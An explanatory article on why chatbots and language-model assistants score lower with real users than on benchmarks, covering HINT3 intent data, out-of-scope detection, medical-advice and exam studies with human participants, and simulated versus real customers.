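The test data in *HINT3* consists of the first messages that three live chatbots received from users over 15 days. The chatbots served a mattress seller, a fitness supplement seller and an online gaming company. The researchers worked at Haptik, a chatbot company, and trained five systems, including Haptik's own, on messages that domain experts had written to imitate customers.

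On messages that matched one of the chatbot's intents, the best accuracy was 73.5% for the mattress chatbot, 84.0% for supplements and 66.5% for gaming. Similar systems had scored above 90% on research datasets such as CLINC150. The mattress figure comes from 231 messages, so its 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 79%. Chance could explain the differences between the three best systems, but not how far they fell below 90%.

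All four chatbot platforms in the comparison misclassified some messages. One user wrote "Trail option are there" to ask about the trial offer, but the platforms classified it as a question about cash on delivery or paying in instalments. Another wrote "Ergo 7272 inches price?" to ask what a mattress costs, but the platforms chose the intent for product features. One training message for that intent was "Features of Ergo mattress", so the product name probably influenced the classification more than the word "price" did.

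### How much the training data explains

The three chatbots had far fewer training messages than the research collections offer, and a system trained on few examples does badly on any test. Qi and colleagues trained systems on only 5 or 30 messages per intent from three research collections (CLINC150, HWU64 and BANKING77) and tested them on the full test sets. The table compares the live chatbots with those systems to check the effect of having few training messages.

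| Test messages | Training messages per intent | BERT-base | Rasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research collections | 5 | 68% to 84% | 44% to 53% |
| Gaming (live) | about 8 | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| Mattresses (live) | about 16 | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Supplements (live) | about 21 | 83.6% | 84.0% |
| Research collections | 30 | 88% to 95% | 72% to 82% |
| Research collections | All available | 92% to 97% | 85% to 90% |

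Rasa's scores on live messages are roughly what it would have achieved on a research collection with equally little training data, so the shortage of examples could explain its whole gap. BERT's score on the gaming messages is about ten points below its worst result with five examples per intent, so something else must have contributed. Possible causes include customers' wording, the uneven spread of training messages across intents, and overlap between the intents.

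Unfamiliar wording can produce scores this low even without live users. When Qi's team trained BERT-base on five messages per intent and tested it on its sets of unfamiliar messages, the model scored between 48% and 65%, which includes the 58.5% for gaming. Developers with small training sets can therefore expect trouble with unusual messages, whether or not real users wrote them.

HINT3 argues that the systems learn accidental patterns rather than meaning. To test this, it removed training messages that meant nearly the same as others, which cut the mattress data from 328 messages to 180. BERT's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.1%, although a system that understood the remaining messages should have lost little. But losing almost half the training data may explain some of the drop, and HINT3 did not check this by removing the same number of messages at random. On the supplement data, where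 it removed 187 of 600 messages, BERT lost only 1.3 points.

### When annotators disagree

People also found the live messages hard to classify. Annotators agreed on the label for 75.8% of the mattress messages, 80.0% of the supplement messages and 73.4% of the gaming messages, and domain experts settled the rest. HINT3 attributes much of the disagreement to overlapping intents. For example, "20 % discount available on emi" is labelled as a question about offers, but every platform chose the intent for EMI, an Indian term for monthly instalments. The customer might have been satisfied with either answer.

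Agreement gives a rough idea of how well a person would score on the same test. Suppose two annotators each match the settled label with probability q, make their mistakes independently, and rarely make the same mistake. They will then agree on about q² of the messages, so

q ≈ √(agreement)

This gives 87% for mattresses, 89% for supplements and 86% for gaming. The best systems scored about 14, 5 and 19 points lower, respectively. Measured against 100%, the best supplement chatbot seems to fail on one message in six, but a careful person might have failed on one in nine.

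The estimate is only a rough ceiling. A system could learn the company's labelling habits better than an annotator does, and annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree and still be wrong. But once a chatbot approaches the human figure, its developers may gain more by merging overlapping intents than by collecting more messages.

### Messages outside the chatbot's scope

The accuracies above exclude out-of-scope messages, which made up 42% of the mattress data, 54% of the supplement data and 72% of the gaming data. When a customer asked the mattress seller, "Covid19 how can you deliver", all four platforms answered as if asked whether the company delivered to a particular postcode.

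The standard measure is out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope messages that the chatbot recognises as such. Raising the confidence threshold increases this recall but also makes the chatbot reject more valid requests. On the mattress data, most systems were highly confident about many out-of-scope messages, so no threshold separated them well from valid requests.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when so many messages are out of scope. A gaming chatbot that replied "I didn't get that" to everything would be right 72% of the time, about as often as the best systems in the study. HINT3 therefore also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for a chatbot that gives every message the same label. The best systems scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

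The labels also reflect the limits of chatbots in 2020. The annotators marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mix of languages as out of scope, so a newer chatbot's correct answer to such a message would count as an error.

### Later results on the same messages

Qi and colleagues added two versions of IBM's Watson Assistant to the comparison. They copied the other products' scores from HINT3 because most providers' terms of use forbid benchmarking. Averaged over the three chatbots, the newer Watson version scored 73.8% on in-scope messages, against 73.0% for Haptik and 59.9% for Microsoft's LUIS. Watson's 0.8-point lead over Haptik means little on these test sets. Haptik's product also averaged highest in Haptik's own study, so buyers should be wary of both rankings.

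By 2025 researchers were using large language models for the difficult messages. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, first chooses an intent. A separate score measures how much the message differs from the training data. If the score is above a threshold, Llama 3.1-8B receives the message with descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents, and either picks one or labels the message out of scope. The team compared this system with a two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) that also uses a language model. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two and the number of messages of each kind.

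| Live chatbot and method | In-scope messages correct | Out-of-scope messages recognised | All messages correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses, two steps | 76.7% | 71.5% | 75% |
| Mattresses, routing | 75.9% | 84.0% | 79% |
| Supplements, two steps | 73.6% | 78.2% | 76% |
| Supplements, routing | 83.0% | 74.4% | 78% |
| Gaming, two steps | 41.1% | 95.0% | 80% |
| Gaming, routing | 55.7% | 74.8% | 69% |

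In-scope accuracy had hardly changed since 2020, and for gaming it was lower. But the 2020 figures were measured at a threshold so low that the systems rejected almost nothing, whereas the newer methods also recognise most out-of-scope messages. Both rely on small language models that newer ones have since outperformed, so the table doesn't show how well a current flagship model could handle these messages.

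The gaming chatbot is another example of how the less useful system can have the higher average accuracy. The two-step method gets 80% of all messages right because it recognises nearly all the out-of-scope ones, but it gets more than half of the in-scope requests wrong, either by rejecting them or by choosing the wrong intent. Routing gets more of the in-scope requests right but only 69% of messages overall, which is less than a chatbot would get by rejecting everything. The better choice depends partly on what happens after a rejection, because a wrong rejection does less harm than a wrong intent if a human agent takes over within a minute.

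Zaera's team also took 6,492 messages from a commercial chatbot that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, and labelled them by hand with 42 intents. The team's best F1 on these messages was 0.857, higher than on any of the HINT3 sets from 2020, so real messages aren't always as hard as those in HINT3. When Llama judged every message, the system recognised 70% of the out-of-scope ones. But only 51% of the messages it declared out of scope really were, so nearly half of the messages it rejected were valid requests. The team gives no score for the same system on a clean test set, so this result doesn't show how large the gap is between clean and real messages.

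### People seeking medical advice

A chat log contains what users typed, but it rarely shows what they wanted or what they did with the reply. A controlled study can record all three. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

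The team randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the website of Britain's National Health Service. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and named a relevant condition more often.

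The conversations show where the correct answers disappeared.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named one when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, of 18 to 32 points, arose because the models learned about the case from participants instead of from the full text. Missing information explains at least part of this loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only some of the relevant symptoms. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with gallstones, for example, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

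The second loss, of at least 31 points, came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A model that handled every wording perfectly would not have solved this problem. If GPT-4o had named a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations and participants had adopted its suggestions at the same rate as before, at most about half of the participants would have answered correctly.

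The study can't show how much of the first loss came from wording alone, because participants varied both their wording and the facts they included. Researchers could separate the two by adding the missing symptoms to each first message, keeping the participant's style, and sending it to the model again.

The 94.9% may also overstate the models' accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to be correct than a person who lists one or two. The participants were healthy people playing a role, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might reduce the first loss, but only tests with people could confirm that it reduces the second.

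### Exam questions in conversation

Exam questions make it easier to compare a model's own score with its users' scores. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement by talking with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-8B. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

The models' accuracy differed from that of their users by an average of 21 percentage points when the models had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmarks, but by 10 points when they could answer freely. About half of the original gap therefore came from the single-letter format rather than from how people behave.

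The remaining difference varied with the model and subject. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Llama made more mistakes, and people sometimes noticed them, so its accuracy didn't fall further when people used it. GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 points when the models answered freely by themselves, but 5 to 9 points when people used them. A buyer who saw only the models' own scores would have picked the better model but greatly overestimated its advantage in use.

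A model's accuracy on a question also predicted its users' accuracy on that question poorly, with a correlation of about 0.45. If both had followed the same pattern, sampling error would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94.

### Simulated and real customers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the customer, as in *τ-bench*. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) adds that this reduces the need for sensitive data from real users. Several studies have since compared simulated customers with people.

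In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out the 165 airline and shopping tasks in *τ-bench* with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases. The researchers also tested the agent with 31 language models playing the customer. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

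The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite wording, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tended to give names and order numbers at the start, while people waited to be asked. The simulated customers also complained less and tended to try another approach when something went wrong. In a small trial on 50 tasks, prompting a simulator to behave more like people brought some of its habits closer to theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

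Part of the difference between people and simulators may come from the automatic check for task success, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both judgements are open to dispute, since a customer can be pleased with a booking that breaks the airline's rules.

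In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an average can also make simulated customers look more realistic than they are. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was 50% by design, close to the 45.2% that participants in the United States reached. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time.

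The first difference comes partly from how the team chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so simulated customers could probably have succeeded on some of the tasks in the 0% group too. The choice of tasks can't explain the second difference, because on average the simulated customers succeeded on more than 60% of all the shopping tasks.

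The study also found large differences between groups. The agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 50.6% of tasks from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those from speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 participants. The gap between dialects remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Dialect probably contributed, but participants phrased their own requests, so the groups may also have differed in what they told the agent. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and could be due to chance.

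In the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients had the same weaknesses. When GPT-4o played the participant, 60.7% of the answers named a relevant condition, nearly twice the share among people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one, whereas people's choices varied. Simulated patients also named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios than people did.

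### Whether altered messages resemble real ones

These comparisons of whole conversations also bear on tests that reword single messages. Language models wrote many of the paraphrases in the earlier experiments. If those models write paraphrases as politely and completely as they write when playing customers, the tests contain too few short and incomplete messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in 24 simulators compared with real users on coding and writing tasks.

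The failed messages in HINT3 suggest which alterations are realistic. A typo generator could easily turn "trial" into "trail". A program that replaces single words would be less likely to produce "Ergo 7272 inches price?", which leaves out most of the sentence and the sign between two measurements. Rewording existing requests would not have produced the questions about delivery during a lockdown, because the subject was new. For the same reason, rewording only in-scope messages will never produce the out-of-scope ones that were so common in the live data.

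None of these studies counts how often each kind of variation occurs in a log and compares those counts with a set of generated tests. An airline could do this with a few hundred messages from its own log. The counts would also give it each variation's share of traffic, which it needs to estimate accuracy in use, and a realistic typo rate. In most of the typo experiments, the researchers chose the rate themselves.

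### What one transcript can prove

In the study by Bean and colleagues, two participants gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of the headache scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain). GPT-4o told one participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

In the second reply, GPT-4o gave dangerous advice to someone who reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The researchers chose this reply as an extreme case from 600 answers in the GPT-4o group, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

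The pair of transcripts doesn't show what caused the difference either. Both participants described the main symptoms, but only the one who received the correct advice said that the headache had come on suddenly. If that detail mattered, testers would have needed to try messages with facts missing to find the fault. If the phrasing mattered, they might have found it with paraphrases. GPT-4o also varies its answers at random, so they might have found it by repeating the same message. The same caution applies when a chatbot's mistake reaches a court or a newspaper, because somebody selected that conversation for its outcome.

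### What live logs leave out

Companies have the best evidence about their own users, but they can rarely share it. Haptik needed its clients' permission to publish the HINT3 messages, and it substituted invented details for any that could identify people or brands. Zaera and colleagues collected messages with users' consent but released neither the messages nor the models they trained on them, so outsiders can't check the labels or test another system on the same data.

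Replacing personal details in a chat log protects users but can make the log less useful for testing. Chatbots miss the details of a request more often than its intent, and names, addresses and booking numbers are the details a company has to remove. If an airline replaces a misspelt surname with a correctly spelt invented one, it also removes an error that the chatbot will have to handle in use.

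At half a minute per message, an annotator would need about 54 hours to label 6,492 messages, and a second opinion on each would double that. The airline can save time by labelling only the messages on which the chatbot was unsure, but it will miss the errors the chatbot made confidently. In the experiments by Zaera and colleagues, the strictest routing setting sent only 70% of the supplement chatbot's out-of-scope messages for a second look and kept DistilBERT's answer for the other 30%.

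A log also covers only a certain period and part of each conversation. HINT3 contains questions about a lockdown that few customers would ask today. It includes only the first message from each user, so it has no corrections, answers to the chatbot's questions or second attempts after a misunderstanding. Later messages have a different bias, because people who have learned that a chatbot understands only simple commands may start to write "cancel ticket", which makes their messages look cleaner than the ones they would have liked to send.

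Users who give up are the hardest to count. Suppose 1,000 customers try to cancel a ticket through an airline's chatbot and 800 reach the end of the conversation, 760 of them successfully. The success rate among completed conversations is 95%. If 50 of the other 200 left because they had found what they needed and 150 left in frustration, the true rate is 81%. Both groups look the same in the log because each conversation just stops. To tell them apart, the airline would have to ask the customers who left, or check whether they later phoned to cancel the same ticket. In a controlled study, researchers can at least count the people who leave. Bean and colleagues lost 101 participants after assigning them to groups, with similar numbers leaving each of the four groups.
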